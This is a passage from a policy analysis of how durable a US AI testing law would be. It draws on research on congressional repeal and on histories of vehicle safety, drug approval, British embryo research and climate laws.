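Congress rarely repeals an important law. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Their later book, *Congress in Reverse* (2020), covers 111 notable repeals over the same period, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). A testing law would therefore probably survive its first few years whether or not the parties stopped fighting over it.

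### When Congress repeals a law

Ragusa and Birkhead used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live and what shortens their lives. Ragusa had applied it in 2010 to repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. In Ragusa and Birkhead's longer record, repeal was most likely when the majority party voted together and had just returned to power after many years in the minority. Ragusa later wrote in *Undoing Past Policies* that control of both Congress and the presidency was only a weak predictor of repeal.

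The Republican Congress elected in 1994 met both conditions. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in Republican unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal that year (an increase of 208%). Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade. Parties seldom return to power after such a long absence, so the estimate rests on a few episodes.

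The model counts how many chambers a party failed to control over the previous ten years, out of a possible ten (two in each of five Congresses). Republicans scored nine in January 1995. If they won back both chambers in November 2028, they would score six in January 2029. By this measure they would have a smaller backlog of Democratic laws to undo, though they might also be more united than in 1995.

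A law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after passage and then drops sharply. For a testing law passed in 2027, those ten years would include three presidential elections, so surviving the first would be only weak evidence that the law will last.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) examined every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were more likely to shrink or end as the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. A change of party control can therefore affect a programme even when its statute remains in force.

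Whether a law works seems to matter less. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix mistakes, and calls lawmakers' claims that it does "cheap talk". If so, the repeal of a testing law would be poor evidence that testing had failed.

Ragusa's explanation of why repeal is hard also fits an AI testing law badly. Like Pierson, Ragusa emphasises resistance from people who would lose money, and a testing law would have fewer such defenders than the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate and health law. In early 2025 Ragusa expected that act to survive partly because its subsidies went to companies in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely". In July 2025 Congress nevertheless ended many of those credits early, while leaving other parts of the law in place.

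### Do votes from both parties help?

Votes from both parties seem to protect a law from repeal. Washington Monthly quotes a book's finding that "partisan laws are more likely to be repealed" regardless of the total number of votes they received. A law that passes the Senate with 60 votes from both parties is safer than one that passes with 60 votes from a single party.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008) appear to have found the opposite in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*. They studied amendments to major laws and concluded that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. But they measured diversity by whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency and by how far the House and Senate disagreed. They also counted a law as changed if Congress strengthened or weakened it, and a bargain between opponents can easily need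 frequent adjustment without being repealed.

A testing law passed by the new Democratic Congress and signed by Trump would be this kind of bargain. The research suggests that Congress would be less likely to repeal it, but more likely to amend it, than a law passed by Democrats alone. Courts would also be more likely to interpret it, since Zilis found that divided government and disagreement between the chambers made major laws more likely to reach them. Frequent amendment doesn't necessarily mean more partisan conflict, since former opponents may propose some of the changes.

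Bipartisan support may appear to protect laws from repeal partly because both parties tend to vote for laws that few people object to. Laws without a clear party divide can still be repealed. Prohibition, the ban on alcohol that took effect in 1920, began without one in Congress. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, describe how the Democrats called for its repeal in their 1932 platform, and the ban ended the next year.

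Congress can also turn against a law without any change in party control. In 1988 both parties voted to cap older Americans' catastrophic medical bills, and in 1989 they voted to repeal the cap. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* presents this as an exception to Ragusa's conditions. Because both parties supported the repeal, it provides little evidence about conflict between them.

### Policies without a statute

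Executive orders last longer than is often assumed. Presidents had formally revoked only about a quarter of those issued between 1937 and early 2021. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied every order revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depended on its own features and on the later political climate. On average, an order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

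Even these figures combine political reversals with the removal of obsolete orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once because they were obsolete, and those account for nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data. The averages therefore understate the risk to an order that the other party has promised to revoke.

Biden's October 2023 AI order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government, but it did not make them run any particular test. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

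If Congress had put the reporting duty in a statute, Republicans would have needed seven Democratic senators to get a repeal bill past a filibuster in 2025. We can't tell from the order's quick end whether they would have left the duty alone or spent the year attacking it.

Some of the work begun under Biden continued. The government's AI Safety Institute kept evaluating models after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and brought its mission closer to the president's priorities. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model of how a president's decisions can last in this way. In the model, an order can gradually weaken the interest groups that oppose it, which makes later reversal less attractive. Biden's order was in force for only fifteen months, so it had little time to have that effect.

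The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, lasted much longer. Congress never passed a statute requiring it, so the decision fell to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency whose majority usually changes with the presidency. Democratic commissioners adopted rules in 2010, and a court struck down most of them in 2014. Democrats adopted stronger rules in 2015, Republicans repealed them in 2017, and Democrats restored them in 2024. All four votes were 3 to 2 along party lines. A federal appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025.

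Voters were much less divided. A University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation survey published in December 2017 found that 83% of people, including 75% of Republicans, opposed repealing net neutrality. The FCC repealed it two days later. In late 2026, voters also agreed on AI while officials were in conflict, and net neutrality suggests that this pattern can last for years. It also suggests that an independent agency will not take the politics out of a decision, at least when each president can choose the agency's majority.

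It is unclear whether a statute would have ended the dispute. AT&T, which had fought the 2015 rules, asked Congress for a statute in 2018, partly because companies disliked planning around rules that might change after every election. This supports the idea that binding law can attract former opponents, but AT&T and the Democrats wanted different statutes. In 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules with only one Republican vote, and the Senate never took it up.

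### Rules written under a statute

A testing law would leave many details to agency rules, which Congress can undo more easily than the law itself. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, simple majorities in both chambers can strike down a recent rule if the president agrees, because the filibuster doesn't apply. The agency then can't issue substantially the same rule again unless a new law allows it.

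Congress had used this power only once before Trump's first term, during which Republicans used it to strike down 16 Obama-era rules, according to NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden’s Agenda?*. Democrats struck down three after Biden took office, as Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* reports. A new Congress can strike down rules that agencies submitted in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains that this matters most after a change of president, because the outgoing president can no longer protect a rule by vetoing the resolution against it.

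Brookings put the cutoff for reviewing Biden's rules at 16 August 2024. If the SAFE AI Act's main duties began in the autumn of 2028, safety standards finished just before then could fall within the review period of the Congress that takes office in January 2029. A hostile majority and president could then strike down the standards without changing the statute.

### What a sunset clause changes

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had approved the weapons ban by 216 votes to 214, with 38 Republicans in favour. A sunset clause, which helped win over hesitant members, limited the ban to ten years.

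In March 1996 a new Republican House voted by 239 to 173 to repeal the federal assault weapons ban. The Senate didn't act, so the ban survived. In March 2004 the Senate voted by 52 to 47 to renew it for another ten years, as part of a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Senators then defeated the whole bill after the gun lobby turned against it. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September, even though President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension.

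Congress did not pass a bill to repeal the ban in 1996 or to renew it in 2004, so the ban stayed in force the first time and expired the second. Because of the sunset clause, opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewal, rather than get the House, the Senate and the president to agree to a repeal.

The parties did not come to agree on the ban during its ten years in force or in the 18 years after it expired. In July 2022 the House voted 217 to 213 to restore a ban, but only two Republicans supported it, down from 38, and the Senate never voted. The sunset clause alone can't explain a fall that large, because the parties had also moved apart on guns in general.

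A deadline can also lead the parties to agree. The strictest parts of the 1965 Voting Rights Act were temporary, and Congress renewed them four times. The 2006 renewal passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 390 to 33. Black voters and civil rights groups had come to rely on the provisions, and few politicians wanted to be seen ending them. The agreement disappeared after the Supreme Court made the central provision unenforceable in 2013. When the House passed a bill to restore that provision in 2021, no Republican voted for it.

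### Laws that last while the parties keep fighting

Repeal requires both chambers and usually the president, so many laws outlast the agreement that produced them. The Affordable Care Act stayed in force through more than 50 repeal votes before the main attempt failed in 2017. The Inflation Reduction Act also stayed in force, though House Republicans had voted 53 times to repeal parts of it by October 2024, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*.

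Members of Congress sometimes sponsor repeal bills without seriously trying to change the law. Between 1953 and 2017, conservative members sponsored an average of 42% more repeal bills per Congress than liberals did, and the difference was larger when conservatives were in the minority. A member of the minority can promise repeal without dealing with the consequences. A single bill to abolish AI testing would therefore be weaker evidence of a serious attempt at repeal than a vote scheduled by a majority that could win it.

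Voters can reward politicians for promising to repeal a law and later punish them for trying to do it. Mayhew and Yan note that House Democrats who had voted against the Affordable Care Act did better in 2010 than those who had voted for it, after allowing for other factors. In 2018, Republicans who had voted against repealing the act did better than those who had voted for repeal.

Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft". The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted trade unions, shows how long conflict over a law can continue after it passes. Democrats called for the repeal of all or part of it in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, and it is still in force. One section lets states ban contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Twenty-six states had such bans by 2023, after supporters and opponents had fought over them state by state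 for more than 75 years. Meanwhile, each party used its appointments to the National Labor Relations Board to move federal labour rulings in its own direction.

Congress can also end a policy by refusing to pay for it. The Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science and technology from the 1970s until the new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. The office has stayed closed since, although Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it. An AI testing office could end the same way. Taking away its funding would be easier than abolishing the duty to test, because some budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority.

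## Case histories: rules that left party politics

The American agencies that regulate cars and medicines have operated for more than half a century, and neither party has made it a goal to abolish them. The British authority that licenses embryo research has faced similarly little party opposition since it opened in 1991. All three began with a binding statute, but it is less clear that the statutes calmed the disputes.

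### Vehicle safety in the United States

Around 50,000 people a year died on American roads in the mid-1960s. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of car safety. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the Senate passed a vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June and the House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August. The final law was much stricter than President Johnson's administration had first proposed. It set up the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In his signing remarks, published by the LBJ Presidential Library (1966), Johnson said its officials would work with carmakers on "reasonable yet realistic" standards.

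The carmakers kept resisting. In a secretly taped meeting in 1971, Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, told President Nixon that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money". Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* includes this quotation and a plea from General Motors to drop the planned requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part.

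Drivers were the more dangerous opponents. When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required interlocks on every 1974 model as a stopgap, according to Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). An interlock stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Congress received furious letters, and the House voted 339 to 49 to kill the requirement, according to Time's *SAFETY*. Given that margin, majorities of both parties must have backed the amendment. A Republican, Louis Wyman, led the effort in the House, and three Democrats sponsored the Senate bill that eventually carried the ban. By the end of October 1974, fourteen months after the interlock rule took effect, NHTSA could no longer require interlocks or continuous buzzers.

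Drivers resented the interlock every time they started the car, even though it was compulsory and already installed. This counts against the idea that people accept a restriction once it is in force. The episode also shows that a safety rule can fail without dividing the parties. AI testing is less likely to provoke this kind of revolt because most voters would never notice it.

The dispute over airbags lasted longer and followed party lines more closely. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) noted that the legislators drafting the interlock ban also had to decide whether the government could force carmakers to install airbags. They gave Congress a veto over any such rule. The Carter administration issued one in 1977, the Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the agency had not justified the withdrawal. In 1984 Reagan's transportation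 secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection unless states with two-thirds of the population required seat belt use. The carmakers, who preferred belt laws to airbags, lobbied the states for such laws.

Iacocca eventually changed sides. He had moved to Chrysler, which made driver's airbags standard on some models in 1988 and advertised them heavily. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to about 90% in 2016. Some manufacturers installed belts that fastened themselves. The mechanisms often broke, but the public response was only "minor grumbling", according to The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011).

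Conflict over vehicle safety therefore took about 25 years to fade after a unanimous vote. The interlock revolt came eight years after the vote, and a new administration cancelled its predecessor's main safety rule after fifteen, so a study at either point would have found continuing conflict. Buyers' demand for safety probably did as much as the statute to end the argument, since companies could advertise airbags and drivers who survived crashes could credit them.

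Some disputes over car safety rules remain. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the Massachusetts House rejected, by 80 votes to 76, a bill that would have let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt. Democrats held most of the seats, so they must have been divided. In January 2026 the Republican congressman Thomas Massie proposed an amendment to cut off funding for a federal rule requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. Critics of the rule feared surveillance and false alarms. The U.S. House rejected the amendment by 268 votes to 164, according to Hoodline (2026). Democrats had won 215 seats at the previous election, so more than 50 Republicans must have voted to keep the funding.

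### Drug approval in the United States

Drug approval is the closest existing model for testing AI before release. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it. The FDA has checked new drugs for safety since 1938, but under the original law a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object in time.

That weakness nearly mattered in 1960, when the Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Oldham Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell abandoned its application. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, and about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's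 *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Congress responded by unanimously passing the Drug Amendments of 1962, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for FDA approval before selling it. The amendments also provided for factory inspections and required the agency to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. An AI law could similarly require a review of models already on sale.

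The thalidomide disaster explains the timing of the law better than its content. Kelsey had used the FDA's existing powers to keep the drug off the market, whereas the law's main new requirement concerned whether drugs worked. According to the FDA's history, the tragedy "focused public attention on pending U.S. legislation". Senator Estes Kefauver had begun work on that legislation before the news broke. He had started with high drug prices, but Congress removed his proposals to weaken drug patents before the final vote. The vote was therefore unanimous partly because Congress had dropped the clauses that companies had fought hardest. Supporters of AI testing could make a similar trade by leaving jobs, copyright and data centres out of their bill.

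The requirement to prove effectiveness has never divided the parties, but people have long argued about how the FDA applies it. In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", because some new medicines reached Europeans years before Americans. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fee programme expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. Critics say the fees make the agency too dependent on the companies it regulates. Pierson's work on interest groups suggests that AI testing could carry the same risk.

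The FDA's independence has been a more partisan subject. In August 2020 President Trump accused FDA officials of delaying COVID-19 vaccines and treatments until after the election. The abortion pill mifepristone, which the FDA approved in 2000, still divides the parties. The agency's general authority can evidently stay out of party politics even when existing partisan disputes draw in individual decisions. By the same reasoning, a test of whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon has a fair chance of remaining a technical matter, while a test for political bias in a chatbot's answers would have almost no chance.

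Drug companies have a reason to defend the drug approval system, but AI developers may not have the same reason to defend mandatory testing. Doctors prescribe approved drugs and insurers pay for them, so approval creates much of a drug's commercial value. AI companies already sell frontier models to hundreds of millions of people without any certificate. Mandatory testing would give them a similar benefit only if large customers or insurers began to insist on it.

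### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The Daily Mail offered to raise money for a research building, then withdrew the offer once people began to debate the morality of IVF, according to *Infertility*, a chapter in a biography of the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1982 the government asked Warnock to chair a committee on the subject. The committee recommended in 1984 that IVF and embryo research continue under a statutory regulator, and that keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days be made a crime.

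The committee set the limit as a number of days, although an embryo's stage of development was closer to what its members cared about. Warnock later explained that a scientist accused of breaking a developmental limit could have argued that this particular embryo was growing slowly, and every case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, "and everyone can keep and examine records."

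The Warnock Report did not calm Parliament. On 15 February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. Two health ministers opposed it, but three colleagues in their department supported it. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had "probably destroyed whatever chance the Warnock Report had". That June, one of the bill's backers told the Commons that members of four parties had supported it, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates. The bill ran out of time, and an attempt to revive it in 1986 also failed.

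The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. By 1990 a health minister could tell the Commons that the government knew of no embryo research in the country without that body's approval. The government's bill would replace the body with a statutory Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Ministers took no collective position on research, and MPs had a free vote on 23 April 1990. Hansard records that they rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193 and then approved licensed research by 362 to 189.

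Voters could have taken little guidance from party leaders. According to the division lists, the leaders of the three largest parties, Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and Paddy Ashdown, all voted against the ban. Its supporters included the Conservatives William Hague and Ann Widdecombe, Labour's Keith Vaz and the Liberal Democrat David Alton.

Opinion in the Commons had moved before the Act existed, so the Act can't have caused the change. Much of the apparent swing was due to attendance. The 1985 vote took place on a Friday, when many MPs are away, and only 45 fewer members voted for a ban in 1990 than in 1985. Some MPs did change sides, including the cabinet minister Douglas Hurd. Five years of orderly voluntary licensing may have helped to persuade them, and doctors had begun to offer visible benefits, such as screening embryos for inherited disease.

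The White House accord could likewise prepare the way for a statute, but AI developers face no threat comparable to the one the embryologists faced. The Commons had just voted to outlaw the embryologists' work, and a licensing law was their best protection against a ban.

The later votes followed the same pattern. *MPs back human embryo studies* (The Irish Times) reported that MPs voted 366 to 174 in December 2000 to extend the permitted research to stem cells. Yvette Cooper, the Labour minister in charge, noted that a Conservative government had steered the original Act through and called the matter "not a party political issue". In 2008, a bill updating the Act passed the Commons unamended, despite attempts to use it to tighten abortion law (Warnock, *Guest leader*, 2008). About 35% of the MPs voting had wanted a ban in 1990 and 32% opposed the extension in 2000, so moral disagreement had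 barely shrunk, but it did not follow party lines.

The 14-day limit was also easy to obey. Warnock pointed out that until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days. That year, researchers destroyed one at 13 days to stay within the law. For 25 years the rule had reassured the public and barely restricted scientists. Warnock wanted to keep it unchanged, partly because she thought its opponents were waiting for a chance to reopen the whole settlement.

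### The same science without a regulator

An American government panel, the Ethics Advisory Board, proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee did. The board ceased to exist within about a year, and no law followed. Since 1996, Congress has instead attached a clause, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, to its annual spending bills. The clause bars federal money for research that destroys embryos. Privately funded laboratories can still do this research, subject to state law, and no national body licenses them.

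That left each president to decide what research to fund. George W. Bush limited federal support in 2001 to stem cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. Policy changed even faster for research on tissue from aborted fetuses, a separate field with similar opponents. The first Trump administration restricted this research, and the Biden administration reversed the restrictions in 2021, according to Scientific American. In January 2026 the second Trump administration stopped the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from funding it. The agency had supported just 77 such projects in 2024, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*, so a party dispute can be intense even when little money is involved.

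On 23 January 2026 the NIH also paused its approval of new embryonic stem cell lines (NIH, 2026). Three months later Roger Wicker, after whom the funding ban is partly named, and 22 other members of Congress wrote to the agency, urging it to "end permanently" all applications for new lines (Grassley, 2026).

Britain's licensing law may not explain why it has avoided the party conflict seen in the United States. American parties had already divided over abortion by 1996, while British parties still treated it as a matter of conscience. The law could plausibly have helped, since it stays in force until Parliament amends it, whereas an American spending clause comes up every year and an agency policy can change with every president. But if the United States had created a licensing authority, the parties might have fought continually over who was appointed to it.

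### Warnock as a model for AI

In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, who used to run public policy at the AI company DeepMind, proposes embryo research as one of three historical models for governing AI. According to a review in the Morning Star, she argues that Warnock's committee produced workable rules during the culture wars of the 1980s, and that IVF stopped being a target of political attacks in Britain but remained one in the United States. She also argues that clear rules encouraged investment in British life sciences.

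In Parliament in January 2026, a Conservative peer, Baroness Harding of Winscombe (a different Harding), asked the government to consider a similar inquiry. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she complained that Britain's AI Security Institute studies what models do but leaves open what they should do. When another peer proposed a commission on superintelligence later that month, the minister praised the institute's research in reply but did not take up the suggestion.

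The Warnock report, five years of voluntary licensing, an organised campaign by scientists and a free vote together settled the matter, eight years after the committee was appointed. The baroness credited the committee with settling both the debate and public opinion, but the vote for Powell's bill, months after the report came out, shows that it settled neither at first.

Some critics object to who settled these rules. The Morning Star's reviewer complains that Harding's "we" means official society and leaves out trade unions. From the other political direction, *Lisa Jardine and Mary Warnock* portrays Warnock as giving the establishment philosophical cover. These complaints have had little effect on the embryology authority, but a committee of eminent people might meet more hostility today, especially in the United States. A partial answer to the critics is that Warnock believed Parliament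 would never have permitted IVF if scientists alone had made the proposals, which is a reason not to let AI developers write their own tests.

A more serious difficulty is that AI has no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit. The computing power used to train a model comes closest, because anyone can compare that figure with a legal threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would track the risk better, but it would bring the expert disputes that Warnock's committee took care to avoid. A single model may also raise several questions at once, because it can write software, give medical advice and help a chemist, while an embryo in a dish raised one main question.

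Ownership also matters. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden told the Lords in June 2026 that private companies are advancing AI, whereas early nuclear technology came from government laboratories. She thought this partly explained why governments hesitate to regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). British embryologists, by contrast, were a small profession that relied on public trust and often on public money. They lacked the means to fund a campaign against their regulator and had little wish to do so.

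### Competing explanations

At least five things could explain why these disputes left party politics. The American dispute over embryo research is a useful check on these explanations because it stayed partisan.

| Possible explanation | US vehicle safety | US drug approval | British embryo research | US embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law with a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
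| Little party conflict at passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A visible disaster | No single one | Yes | No | No |
| Early acceptance by those regulated | No | Only after thalidomide | Yes | Never tested |
| A line that non-experts could apply | No | No | Yes | Proposed but not enacted |

Disasters can prompt legislation, but Britain passed its embryo research law without one. BioEdge quotes Warnock as saying that the 14-day limit was the only reason her proposals got through Parliament. She may be right about Britain, but she was not a neutral judge of her own rule. Drug approval has lasted longer than the 14-day limit, even though only specialists can apply its standard. Carmakers eventually accepted a law they had opposed for two decades, but the dispute lasted about as long as their opposition.

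These cases cannot separate the first two explanations. Every law that left party politics had passed with little party conflict, so the law may have calmed the parties, or they may already have been calm. The two explanations together are also not enough, because several American environmental laws passed by similarly lopsided votes and later divided the parties. A federal AI testing law would probably start from a worse position than any of the three. It would not pass unanimously while the president opposes binding rules, and it would not get a British-style free vote, in which party leaders stay neutral.

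Another problem is that people looking for a model for AI pick laws that worked out well, so these three histories can't show whether party conflict faded after nine in ten safety laws or only one in ten. Finding the true rate would require listing every major safety statute from a given period before checking what happened to it, much as Ragusa and Birkhead did for repeals, and then measuring party conflict at fixed intervals after passage. The list would also have to include failed proposals, such as that of the Ethics Advisory Board, which recommended the same limit as Warnock five years earlier and in a larger country, but which hardly anyone cites as a model for AI.

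## Case histories: laws that became party issues after they passed

The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed Congress about as easily as the vehicle safety law had four years earlier. The Senate vote was 73 to 0 and the House vote 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group. Britain's Climate Change Act and Ohio's renewable energy law also passed almost unanimously. All three became party issues six to 25 years after they passed.

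### The Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit air pollution that endangered public health or welfare. In 1989 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, proposed a major revision to reduce acid rain, urban smog and toxic emissions, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. Its passage ended what the Los Angeles Times' *New Clean Air Act Passed by House After 10 Years* (1990) called one of the longest and most bitter legislative fights of the decade, but the fight was mainly between regions and industries. In the first Senate vote, Republicans supported the bill by 39 to 6 and Democrats by 50 to 5, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*. All five Democratic opponents came from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, which mined or burned large amounts of high-sulphur coal. The House passed the final version by 401 votes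 to 25.

The parties split soon afterwards. In 1995 the new Republican House majority tried to use the EPA's budget bill to block enforcement of environmental rules, though around 50 Republicans broke with their party. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) compared the parties' scores from 1970 to 2015. Republicans scored modestly below Democrats at first, and by the end they voted against the League's position almost unanimously. The League chooses which votes to count and may have picked more divisive ones over time, but that could hardly explain the whole change.

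In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), the political scientist David Karol traces the split to each party's allies. Environmental groups increasingly worked with Democrats, while the industries that faced the costs moved closer to Republicans. Politicians divided over the issue before voters did.

In 1997, Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%. Gallup also found that the partisan gap on whether humans were the main cause grew from 17 points in 2001 to 41 in 2016.

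The split was widest among people who were likely to follow politics. Between 2001 and 2008, Democrats and Republicans with college degrees were 30 points apart on whether the effects of global warming had begun, compared with 15 points for those without degrees. People who said they understood global warming very well were also more divided than those who didn't. This is what we would expect if voters took their views from party leaders, who were sending clear cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2016) recounts a Senate argument in which a Republican brought a snowball into the chamber to cast doubt on global warming and a Democrat answered him.

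The Clean Air Act can't have caused the first part of this split directly, because the EPA didn't limit greenhouse gases until 2010. Dunlap and colleagues describe how fossil fuel companies, business groups and conservative think tanks organised against a proposed national climate law and international treaties, and helped to block the law during President Obama's first term. Congress's failure to pass the law did not calm the dispute. The parties could likewise move further apart on AI if Congress did nothing.

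The Clean Air Act became central to the climate dispute because Congress wrote it so broadly. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under the Act. Two years later the EPA found that vehicle emissions endangered public health and welfare. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* describes this "endangerment finding" as the legal basis for nearly all climate rules under the Act. Few members who voted for the Act in 1970 could have expected it to limit carbon dioxide from cars, so their agreement did little to help people defend those limits.

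Opponents first tried to change the statute. In April 2011 the House voted 255 to 172 to remove greenhouse gases from the Act, but the Senate split 50 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed. The dispute then moved to the EPA and the courts. Obama's EPA issued a rule on carbon emissions from power plants in 2015, and the Supreme Court suspended it before it took effect. The first Trump administration replaced the rule, and the Biden administration issued its own in 2024. The second Trump administration rescinded the power plant rules in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's EPA Rollback May Complicate Its Own Supreme Court Climate Strategy*, which relied on reporting by Politico.

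The EPA had already repealed the endangerment finding itself on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). States, health and environmental groups and some industry groups asked a federal appeals court in Washington to order the agency to reconsider (E&E News, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while one group of challengers pursued its case (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Analysts expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead*, 2026). If the justices decided that the Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, a later president could not restore the rules without new legislation.

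Congress has not overhauled the Clean Air Act since 1990, and the parties have instead fought over how far the existing law reaches. A broadly written AI testing law could lead to similar fights. Regulators might begin by requiring tests for biological weapons and later use the same "serious risk" clause to cover job losses or political bias, on which the parties disagree. A short list of named dangers would prevent that, but Congress would have to vote again to add each new danger.

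### Britain's Climate Change Act

Parliament wrote a climate target into Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero. Governments must meet the target through carbon budgets, which are legal caps on total emissions over five years. They must set each budget 12 years before it begins, with Parliament's approval.

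An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each carbon budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to the reports but can reject the advice, and they choose how to cut emissions. The courts can hold them to their legal duties. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that a Conservative government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful. The Act is an imperfect parallel for AI testing because it binds the government and not companies.

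Hardly anyone in the House of Commons opposed the Climate Change Bill. Carbon Brief counts 465 MPs in favour and five against, all Conservatives. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) counts only three opponents, probably because it leaves out two MPs who acted as tellers. The Conservatives had helped to create the law. Their leader, David Cameron, wanted to improve the party's image and published his own draft bill in September 2006, while Tony Blair's Labour government still thought legislation unnecessary. A former aide recalled the environment secretary, David Miliband, saying that Labour could not be the only major party against such a law.

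Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 politicians, officials, business representatives and policy experts, and concluded that the agreement between the parties had held for ten years. In 2011, critics of the fourth carbon budget won a promise to review it, but the government kept the budget unchanged after the review. In 2012, Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, became environment secretary, but his officials still produced a national plan for adapting to climate change because the Act required one. Before the 2015 election, the main party leaders jointly promised to honour the Act, even as their parties argued about fracking, renewable energy and energy bills.

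A later article, *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), reported that interviewees thought the Act had given policy a firm long-term direction and made it better informed, but disagreed about whether it offered enough protection against political backsliding. Interviews with insiders are good evidence of how the Act changed the work of government, but they couldn't show how long Conservative support would last.

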